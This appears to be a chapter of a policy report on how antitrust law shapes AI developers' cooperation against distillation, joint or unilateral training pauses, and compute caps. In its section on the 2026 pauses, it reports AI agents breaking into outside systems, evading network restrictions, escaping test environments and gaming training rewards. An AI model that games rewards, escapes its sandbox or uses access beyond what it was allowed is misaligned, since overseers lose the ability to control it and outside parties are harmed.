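In testimony to the U.S. Senate, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described distillation as a way to generate large amounts of training data automatically. A distiller opens accounts with a leading developer, sends a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without needing the original model's weights. It still has to pay for computing power and a model to start from, but it avoids much of the cost of working out how to produce good answers.

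A hypothetical example shows why this worries developers. If a developer spends $2 billion on a model and sells it to 50 million subscribers, it has to recover $40 from each of them on top of its running costs. A rival that gets most of the same ability for $100 million has to recover only $2 per subscriber from the same number of subscribers, so it can charge far less without losing money.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026) explains that unauthorised distillation could let DeepSeek benefit from OpenAI's expensive training without paying for it. Many Chinese developers also release their models' weights, which lets other companies run them and sell access cheaply. In November, Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*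 (2026) described cheaper Chinese open-weight models as eroding the American companies' commercial edge.

A developer can charge a premium for a new model only until somebody offers a comparable one for less. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and now lead by 4 to 6. He said distillation had helped narrow the gap, though it is unclear by how much.

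Developers also have safety reasons to oppose distillation. A copy doesn't reliably inherit the original's safeguards, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply train away its refusals. But the revenue lost to distillation would be reason enough to cooperate, so cooperating is a net commercial gain for developers.

### What the companies shared

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed distillation campaigns against their models in early 2026. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. Its sources were people familiar with the matter, and the companies do not appear to have published what they exchanged.

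The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed the kinds of information that would help: details of suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from, their patterns of behaviour, and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a short code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

Suppose Anthropic notices 300 new accounts on neighbouring network addresses, all sending long series of similar programming questions. They might belong to a distiller or to a large customer that has just signed up its staff. If OpenAI and Google are receiving the same questions from the same addresses, a distiller is much more likely. A distiller can also spread its questions across several developers so that none of them sees enough to suspect it. Meserole testified that the necessary information "is distributed amongst a wide array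 of industry actors".

The companies were unsure how much of this they could lawfully exchange. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the antitrust agencies that, according to Bloomberg, the companies would cooperate more if the rules were clearer. Just Security quotes Meserole's June testimony that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

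In its summary, Just Security says American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. This seems to contradict Bloomberg's account, but both can be right if the companies help each other recognise distillers and then respond separately.

There is no public sign that the sharing has grown since June. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) reported in September that the companies were still warning about distillation attacks. Some distillers buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop than a direct attack. Sharing lists of suspicious accounts would do little against that method, so the continued warnings do not show that the companies are sharing too little.

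### Why acting together is riskier than sharing warnings

For antitrust purposes, distillation differs from most cyberattacks because the distiller is often a paying customer that wants to compete with the company it buys from. A bank that warns other banks about malware harms nobody who could reasonably complain, but leading developers that jointly cut off a distiller are competitors agreeing not to supply a potential rival. The New York Stock Exchange lost the *Silver* case over a similar cut-off.

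The antitrust risk of sharing a warning depends on what the companies do with it. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about suspicious addresses and OpenAI decides for itself whether to block them, a plaintiff would have little to challenge. If they agree that each will block any account the other flags, a start-up or university laboratory flagged by mistake could lose both suppliers at once and sue for treble damages.

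Developers could take a stronger countermeasure by agreeing to offer their newest models only to trusted customers at first. Just Security explains that they might need to do this together because, if several companies have comparable models, a distiller needs access to only one. A developer that restricted access alone would lose sales and might protect very little. But Just Security acknowledges that such an agreement could resemble an output restraint, which courts may condemn per se.

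### The precedent of cyber-threat sharing

In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies also hesitated to share cyber threat information with competitors because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. That April, the agencies said in a joint statement that they did not believe antitrust "is – or should be – a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

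The statement did not bind private plaintiffs or state enforcers, and enough uncertainty remained that Congress acted. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of December 2015, private entities do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange certain information, or help each other, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the Act may not have changed much about what the law allowed, but it made the law far clearer.

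This history supports the idea that lawyers can deter companies from cooperation that is probably legal. It doesn't show how often this happened, since the agencies found only that "some" companies hesitated.

The exemption offers limited help against distillation. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that solely violates consumer terms of service, and the main complaint against many distillers is that they violated such terms. The exclusion may not apply to a distiller that uses stolen accounts, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on that. Just Security says the Act does not cover the current set of AI risks.

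ICLE wants the agencies to confirm that companies can exchange technical threat data regardless of market share, provided they leave out prices, output and other sensitive commercial information. A list of hostile network addresses would easily meet that condition, but account records might not, because they can reveal a developer's customers and how much those customers use its products. A safe harbour for health-care data, which the agencies withdrew in 2023, required information to be more than three months old and to come from at least five contributors. Three developers exchanging data on this week's suspicious accounts would have failed both requirements.

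The 2015 exemption is close to expiring. Congress let it lapse after 30 September 2025, and lawmakers revived it on 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). It lapsed again on 30 January 2026, and the president signed a renewal four days later, according to Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. Companies that had kept sharing during the lapses were therefore covered, but they could not have counted on this.

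Congress has since extended the Act to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). It was still in force in early December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

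If companies shared much less during the Act's six-week lapse in 2025 than before and after it, that would suggest that legal protection matters to them. It would not show that antitrust protection in particular matters, because the Act also protects companies from other kinds of liability and keeps some of what they share confidential.

When AI companies began sharing information about distillation, they had no comparable statement or exemption, and the agencies had already withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted in 2024 that without guidance or a safe harbour, in-house lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees". The distillation sharing and the 2025 model tests count against that prediction if either was significant.

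In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help the private sector coordinate against distillation. But that month the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division declined to discuss the companies' arrangement and said collaboration in AI was something "we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

### Partnerships and hiring deals

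AI companies have also gone ahead with profitable deals that drew antitrust scrutiny. In March 2024, Microsoft agreed to pay the AI developer Inflection about $650 million for access to its models and hired most of its staff. Both companies had signed the White House commitments eight months earlier. By June the FTC was investigating whether they had structured the deal to avoid a merger review.

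Google made a similar arrangement in August 2024 with Character.AI, a chatbot company, licensing its technology and hiring its co-founders. The Justice Department was investigating that deal by May 2025. In July 2025, Google again licensed technology and hired senior staff, this time from Windsurf, which made an AI programming assistant, in a $2.4 billion deal. The investigation evidently did not deter Google from this type of deal.

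The Office of Senator Warren (2026) called these deals de facto mergers in a letter to the antitrust agencies and accused the companies of trying to evade review. The office noted that the FTC's chair had announced in January 2026 that the agency would examine the deals.

Investments and cloud partnerships raise related concerns. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. All three investors also supply computing power and sell their own AI products. FTC staff examined these partnerships in a January 2025 report. In their letter, the senators quote its warning that such arrangements might risk "locking in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms". The report was a study and contained no accusation that any of the companies had broken the law.

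These deals are imperfect comparisons with a joint pause because different legal tests apply. The Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Courts examine the market to apply this test and do not condemn acquisitions per se. An agency that objects usually tries to block or undo the deal, and it can also seek a penalty if the companies failed to give required advance notice. Executives who agree to hold back competing products face greater legal risk, including treble damages and possibly a criminal investigation.

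Efficiencies are also easier to show for a deal than for a pause. Microsoft could argue that Inflection's engineers would build better products with Microsoft's computing power. Amazon could argue that its money pays for models Anthropic could not otherwise afford to train. Courts can weigh these benefits because they concern the products customers get, whereas *Professional Engineers* rules out the public-safety argument for a pause.

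The structure of the hiring deals can be evidence of legal caution. If the senators are right, Microsoft and Google avoided ordinary acquisitions because of antitrust law, so the law affected how they made the deals but didn't stop them.

Companies that badly wanted a pause would probably look just as hard for a legally safer way to arrange one. Felstead's comparison of pause designs shows that some are easier to defend than others, yet no developer has publicly tried a version in which each company signs separately with the same auditor. This supports the cost explanation, but only weakly, because a pause is harder to disguise or restructure than an acquisition. A version safe enough for the lawyers may give each company little assurance that its rivals will stop.

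| Activity | Legal exposure | Commercial cost to the larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing signs of distillation, with each developer responding alone | Low to medium, depending on what the data reveals about customers | Negative |
| Agreeing to block the same accounts (hypothetical) | Medium, or high if it shuts out a competitor | Negative, unless they block many genuine customers |
| Agreeing to restrict access to new models (hypothetical) | High | Uncertain: they lose early sales but may keep their lead for longer |
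| Investments and cloud partnerships | Medium | Negative |
| Hiring-and-licensing deals | Medium | Negative |

### Two readings of the distillation case

The distillation case can be read as showing that companies accept legal risk when doing so protects their revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanged information without an exemption, while their lawyers were unsure what the law allowed. Microsoft's and Google's deals fit the same pattern. On this view, a company that cites antitrust as its reason not to pause is applying a stricter standard to cooperation that would cost it money.

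The other reading is that legal uncertainty limited what companies did even when cooperation would have been profitable. They discussed how to identify distillation but, by Meserole's account, not how to counter it. Commercial cost cannot easily explain this, because effective countermeasures would have protected their revenue. If lawyers can hold companies back from cooperation that would profit all of them, they could presumably also hold them back from a pause.

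The choice between these readings depends partly on how one describes what happened. The earlier illustrative calculation gave risky sharing a probability of 0.8 under the cost explanation and 0.4 under the antitrust explanation, which doubled the odds in favour of cost. The same invented probabilities can be divided between partial sharing, in which companies exchange warnings, and full cooperation, in which they also agree on countermeasures:

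| Outcome | Probability under cost | Probability under antitrust | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 to 1 for cost |
| Warnings only | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.75 to 1 for antitrust |
| No sharing | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 to 1 for antitrust |

With these numbers, the antitrust explanation is favoured if we count the fact that the companies shared only warnings, and the cost explanation is favoured if we count only that they shared something. The first description is the better one to rely on because it uses more of the evidence.

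The companies may also have had business reasons to stop at warnings. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries could limit collaboration. A developer might not want its competitors to know who its largest customers are, or how it detects suspicious behaviour. If such reasons raise the probability of partial sharing under the cost explanation from 0.20 to 0.40, the observation barely favours that explanation, by about 1.1 to 1.

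Meserole's testimony is the main evidence that antitrust was the reason, but his members would benefit from clearer legal protection. The Just Security article also comes from an interested organisation, the Law Reform Institute, which advised on a pending bill that would exempt this kind of cooperation. Google has endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). These interests justify some caution, but they do not make the testimony implausible. Companies that lose money to distillation have little reason to invent an obstacle to stopping it, although they might exaggerate one to win a broader exemption.

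If Meserole is right, his account also implies a rough minimum for the legal costs the companies fear. If joint countermeasures would save a developer $200 million a year after expenses, and it still refuses to discuss them because of antitrust, it must consider the legal risk worse than losing that amount each year. Its lawyers would probably consider a joint pause at least as risky. But a pause might also cost the developer billions of dollars in lost business, and an antitrust exemption would not change that.

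## Joint and unilateral pauses

In a coordinated pause, several developers stop some development or deployment under the same conditions. Researchers have worked out in some detail how frontier developers could do this. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their own work, which gives some idea of what a company will give up without an agreement.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause by all the main developers, and a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. According to Felstead, tens of thousands of people signed. They included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. No developer paused, as the Future of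 Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

The letter included no way for a company to check whether its rivals had stopped. The proposed pause would also have held OpenAI at GPT-4 while allowing its rivals to keep training until they caught up. We can therefore infer little about antitrust from the letter's failure, as with the absence of a joint pause in general.

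### How coordinated pausing would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published a more detailed plan later in 2023. Their scheme, as Felstead summarises it, has five steps:

1. *Test.* Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. *Pause.* If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. *Notify.* The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
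4. *Investigate.* Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. *Resume.* Work restarts only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

During the pause, developers also hold back related research, so that nobody else can easily reproduce the dangerous capability.

Unlike the six-month pause in the letter, this one starts with evidence of a specific danger and ends when developers have dealt with it. The difficulty is deciding which models are "similar". Suppose one company's model can design a new pathogen, and two rivals have models of about the same size that have not shown this ability. If their models count as similar, the rivals have to hold back products that nobody has found to be dangerous. If they don't, the rivals can carry on and take the first company's customers. A broad definition therefore makes the scheme look more like an output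 restriction, while a narrow one means the company whose model fails loses more business.

### How firmly to bind the companies

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges a developer to pause. In the *voluntary* version, developers face only public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust concern with this version because a developer that decides on its own to pause has not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who alleges only parallel conduct cannot get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

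In the *contractual* version, the developers negotiate a contract in which they promise to commission outside tests, notify the other parties of a failure, and pause. Felstead considers this a serious antitrust risk because it is an agreement to restrict output.

In the *mutual-auditor* version, each developer signs its own contract with the same outside auditor and promises to stop if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead thinks that the promise to stop for another developer's failure could work like a joint restraint even though the rivals never sign anything together. A plaintiff could add that each company signed only because it knew the others were signing, as the toy makers did in *Toys "R" Us*. But Felstead suggests that an independent auditor applying objective tests, with no discretion over the result, might give the companies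 a plausible argument for the rule of reason.

Dropping the promise to stop for a rival's failure would remove most of the legal risk. But each company would then stop only for its own failures, which is close to what the companies had already promised at Seoul.

| Version | What makes a developer stop | Legal exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low | Rivals may carry on |
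| Mutual auditor, own failures only | Its contract with the auditor | Low | Rivals may carry on |
| Mutual auditor, any developer's failure | Its contract with the auditor | Medium to high | One company's failed test holds back another's products |
| Contract between developers | Its contract with its rivals | High | A court may condemn it per se |
| Law or regulation | A public mandate | Low | A legislature or regulator has to act |

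### Why a credible pause looks like an agreement

A developer that would like everyone to stop still has to be fairly sure that its rivals will. The earlier example of the more cooperative kind of company shows how sure. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other developer stopping. With the same payoffs (3 if both stop, 2 if both carry on, 2.5 for carrying on while the other stops and 0 for stopping alone), it should stop only if

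3*p* > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* has to be above 0.8. With three rivals, any one of which could spoil the pause by carrying on, it would need to be about 93 percent confident in each of them, if their decisions are independent. An encouraging remark from a rival's chief executive is unlikely to produce that much confidence.

Commitment and verification can sustain a joint pause. A contract with penalties gives each rival a reason to keep its word, and inspections let a developer restart quickly if a rival cheats. Anthropic similarly wrote in its June 2026 essay, as quoted by Felstead, that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

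A plaintiff would look for the same things. The trigger and the conditions for restarting are the terms of the agreement, notices of failed tests are communications between competitors, and penalties are evidence that the companies meant to bind each other. Cartels, like safety pauses, need a way to detect cheating. George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that collusion breaks down if the firms can't detect secret cheating. A judge who finds competitors inspecting each other's output could therefore reasonably suspect a cartel.

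Verification is less risky than commitment, though. Each developer could independently let outside evaluators confirm publicly how much training it is doing, without promising a rival anything. Rivals would then know whether it had stopped, but not how long the pause would last. Some of the information, such as the size and timing of training runs, would also be commercially sensitive.

### Anthropic drops its promise to stop

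Anthropic used to promise that it would pause AI development if necessary, even if other developers did not. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy, which said Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

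Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

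Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also doubted that any company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

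Anthropic did not mention antitrust law in that explanation. This is weak evidence that antitrust law was not the obstacle, since a company that felt the law was blocking a joint solution could easily have said so there. But a collective action problem is the kind an agreement could solve, so antitrust could still matter.

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do:

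- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
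- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it will not necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover the case in which a less careful competitor is close behind, which may well be the usual one. Anthropic has committed to delay when doing so would set it back relatively little, either because it has time to spare or because its careful competitors are making similar sacrifices. A company might write such a policy because it cares mainly about market share, or because it sincerely believes that stopping would give the lead to somebody worse.

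### The June 2026 offer

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay about AI systems that could design and build their own successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote it (Quartz, 2026). In the essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It said a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic argued that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

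The statement is consistent with the February policy, because both make Anthropic's restraint depend on its competitors. It made the offer more explicit and extended the idea from matching competitors' safeguards to stopping when they stop.

Neither text is an agreement by itself, just as a shop that advertises price matching has not agreed on prices with anyone. The legal risk would grow if rivals answered. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew the others had received the same request. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had discussed it among themselves. If several developers answered Anthropic's offer with matching promises and then stopped together,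 a plaintiff would probably cite this case. The developers could reply that each had its own safety reasons to stop, which would be more convincing if each had found a problem in its own models.

### What companies stopped on their own

In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic found such problems. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let each type of work resume as it became safe. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on its newest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company had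 never before paused part of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks under its safety policy. Forlini reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risks. OpenAI nevertheless released the model on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

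Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI's disclosure in July had prompted the investigation that found these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes earlier interruptions. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new product features.

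OpenAI paused training again in September. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a test environment got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Five days later, the company paused training of its newest models and decided not to restart the affected run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again in future.

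| Company and date of disclosure | What it paused | Length | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research and product work |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold when announced | The same |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused when announced | Other training and existing products |
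| Anthropic, 31 August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Over when announced | Other training and existing products |
| OpenAI, 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its newest models | No end date when announced | ChatGPT and the public API |

All of these pauses carried low legal exposure because each company acted alone and for its own reason. This holds even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses overlapped and each company eventually knew about the other's. The commercial cost was medium. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. But neither company stopped selling its products, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither was stopping development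 altogether.

Anthropic distinguishes this kind of pacing within a company from pacing across the industry, which it says needs coordination between governments and companies. Outside critics also wanted more than separate pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards non-profit, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company.

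### A comparison with China

Chinese developers offer a rough comparison, because US antitrust law is not their main constraint. That law can apply to foreign companies whose agreements affect American buyers, and American customers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing export prices and volumes. But in 2021 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of deference to China, whose law had required the makers to coordinate.

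China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors to agree to limit output or restrict the development of new technology. Unlike US law under *Professional Engineers*, it lets companies defend some agreements that serve public interests such as environmental protection or disaster relief, if the agreements do not seriously restrict competition and consumers share the benefits. Chinese developers that wanted a joint safety pause would therefore have an argument that American developers lack, and they could ask the government to order or approve the pause.

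In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed body. They promised measures such as safety teams, testing before release, protection of data and infrastructure, and more transparency. The commitments resemble the White House commitments of 2023 and do not include a joint limit on training. Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments.

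There is no public sign that Chinese developers have jointly slowed or capped development. The closest they have come to a shared restriction was in June 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the start-up Moonshot disabled or restricted photo recognition in their chatbots during the national university entrance exams to prevent cheating. The restrictions lasted only a few days and did not limit what the companies could build. This suggests that competitors can restrict their products simultaneously when they lose little by doing so and the government clearly wants it.

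If US antitrust law were the only thing preventing a pause, Chinese developers, which are largely outside its reach, should be more likely to have one. Their failure to pause is only weak evidence against that explanation, because they may have other reasons not to. They are behind the American leaders, so a pause among themselves would leave them further behind. They may also worry less about the risks, or distrust the Americans who warn of them. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it called for a slowdown. US antitrust law would still apply to the American companies in a pause that included both countries.

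### What a refusal to stop alone can show

Anthropic's changed policy is good evidence that it considers stopping alone too damaging to itself, or too ineffective, to promise. But the change is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if a joint pause were lawful, because a company willing to stop with its rivals may still refuse to stop alone. No developer has yet had to decide whether to join a lawful pause that it trusted its rivals to keep.

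Statements help only a little, because the companies don't yet have to give anything up to make them. Anthropic made its conditional offer, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries".

The pauses of 2026, by contrast, seem to suggest that antitrust was the obstacle to a joint pause, because commercial cost cannot easily explain why OpenAI did not join its rivals in a two-week one. OpenAI paused some of its most important training for two weeks while its competitors were free to continue, and it would have lost less ground if they had all stopped at the same time.

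The companies may not have needed an agreement, though. OpenAI paused to repair its own test environments and monitoring, which it could do whether or not Google kept training. Agreement matters most for a pause long enough for rivals to catch up, or one meant to give researchers and governments time to deal with risks that no company can fix by itself. Such a pause would have a much higher commercial cost than a two-week repair, so OpenAI's decision to stop for repairs does not show that it would accept that cost.

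The answer may also differ from company to company. By early September, Anthropic was only the second leading developer to disclose a training pause, according to Nolan, although Axios had reported that Meta's models also escaped their test environments. A single competitor determined to keep training can spoil a joint pause. If each of five developers independently had a 70 percent chance of joining a lawful pause, the chance that all five would join would be about 17 percent. An antitrust exemption could therefore fail to produce a pause even if most of the companies wanted one.

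## Compute caps and release dates

Rivals that would not agree to pause development might still agree to slow it down. They could cap the computing power they use to build new models, or release them on a shared schedule. Either arrangement would let each company keep selling its current products, so it should cost them less than a full pause. Nobody has shown that frontier developers have adopted either.

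### What a compute cap would limit

A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power that developers use to train or run models. The simplest version limits the number of arithmetic operations in one training run. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach it. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could check whether it had complied. But the company could still train a more capable model with the same number of operations by improving its algorithms, or do more of its work in separate, smaller runs.

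A cap on total capacity would limit how many chips a company owns or rents. Inspectors can find data centres more easily than they can reconstruct a training run. But companies use the same chips to serve customers, so the cap would also restrict sales of existing models.

Companies could instead limit how fast they increase the computing power used to train their models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this computing power had been growing four- to fivefold a year for leading models. If developers agreed to double it each year instead of quadrupling it, they would use 4 times the original amount after two years, rather than 16 times. This cap would restrict developers only slightly at first, but more each year.

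The most detailed recent plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would move computing power away from research that makes models more capable and towards customers and safety work. In its example, the share going to capabilities research falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and the share serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. In a companion post, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

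Capping the share of computing power that a company uses for capabilities research causes a one-time delay but does not lower the growth rate. If a company cut that share from 66 percent to 15 percent while its total computing power doubled every year, its capabilities research would return to its old level in a little over two years.

### Reporting and enforcement

Under this plan, each company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, the hours used and who started it. It would convert the hours to a common unit, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Any research that improves capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as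 capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the figures.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown. A company could run experiments on computers outside the reporting system, or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were trying to cheat.

They also want companies to publish the figures where a false statement has legal consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. That would punish lying about computing power, but openly exceeding an agreed cap would require a different penalty. A company's rivals could declare themselves free to exceed the cap too, which would end the slowdown. The rivals could demand payment under a contract, which would be strong evidence of an agreement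 to restrain trade. Or they could ask chip suppliers and cloud companies to cut off the offender, which would look like a boycott.

Even the reporting carries some antitrust risk. Figures published every two weeks would show rivals how much each company was investing in its next model. They would also be much more recent than the agencies' safe harbour for health care, now withdrawn, allowed, since it required data to be at least three months old. Publishing the figures is safer than exchanging them privately, though, and a company could do it without promising to limit anything.

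### How a cap differs from a legal threshold

The compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act (10²⁵ operations) and SB 53 (10²⁶) only determine which developers have extra duties. A developer that exceeds either threshold is still allowed to train a model a hundred times larger.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed another compute threshold in June 2026. Models above it would have to undergo independent testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, however far above the threshold it was. A company can therefore support such a law without endorsing a compute cap.

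### Caps that developers have suggested

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023) suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models. It did not propose a number or a date.

The idea of joint limits returned in 2026. In September, Amodei called for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", though he added that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In October, The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had described to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November Jakub Pachocki proposed limits that use perplexity as a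 shared measure.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model always gives the correct next piece a probability of 25 percent, its perplexity is 4; at 50 percent, it is 2. Lower is better, so an industry limit would presumably forbid scores below some value. Unlike a compute cap, this would catch a company that used better algorithms to build a stronger model with the same computing power. But the companies would have to test on the same secret text and adjust for differences in how their models divide it up. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in what they can do after reinforcement learning. That may be one reason the limits described in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) would be based only partly on perplexity.

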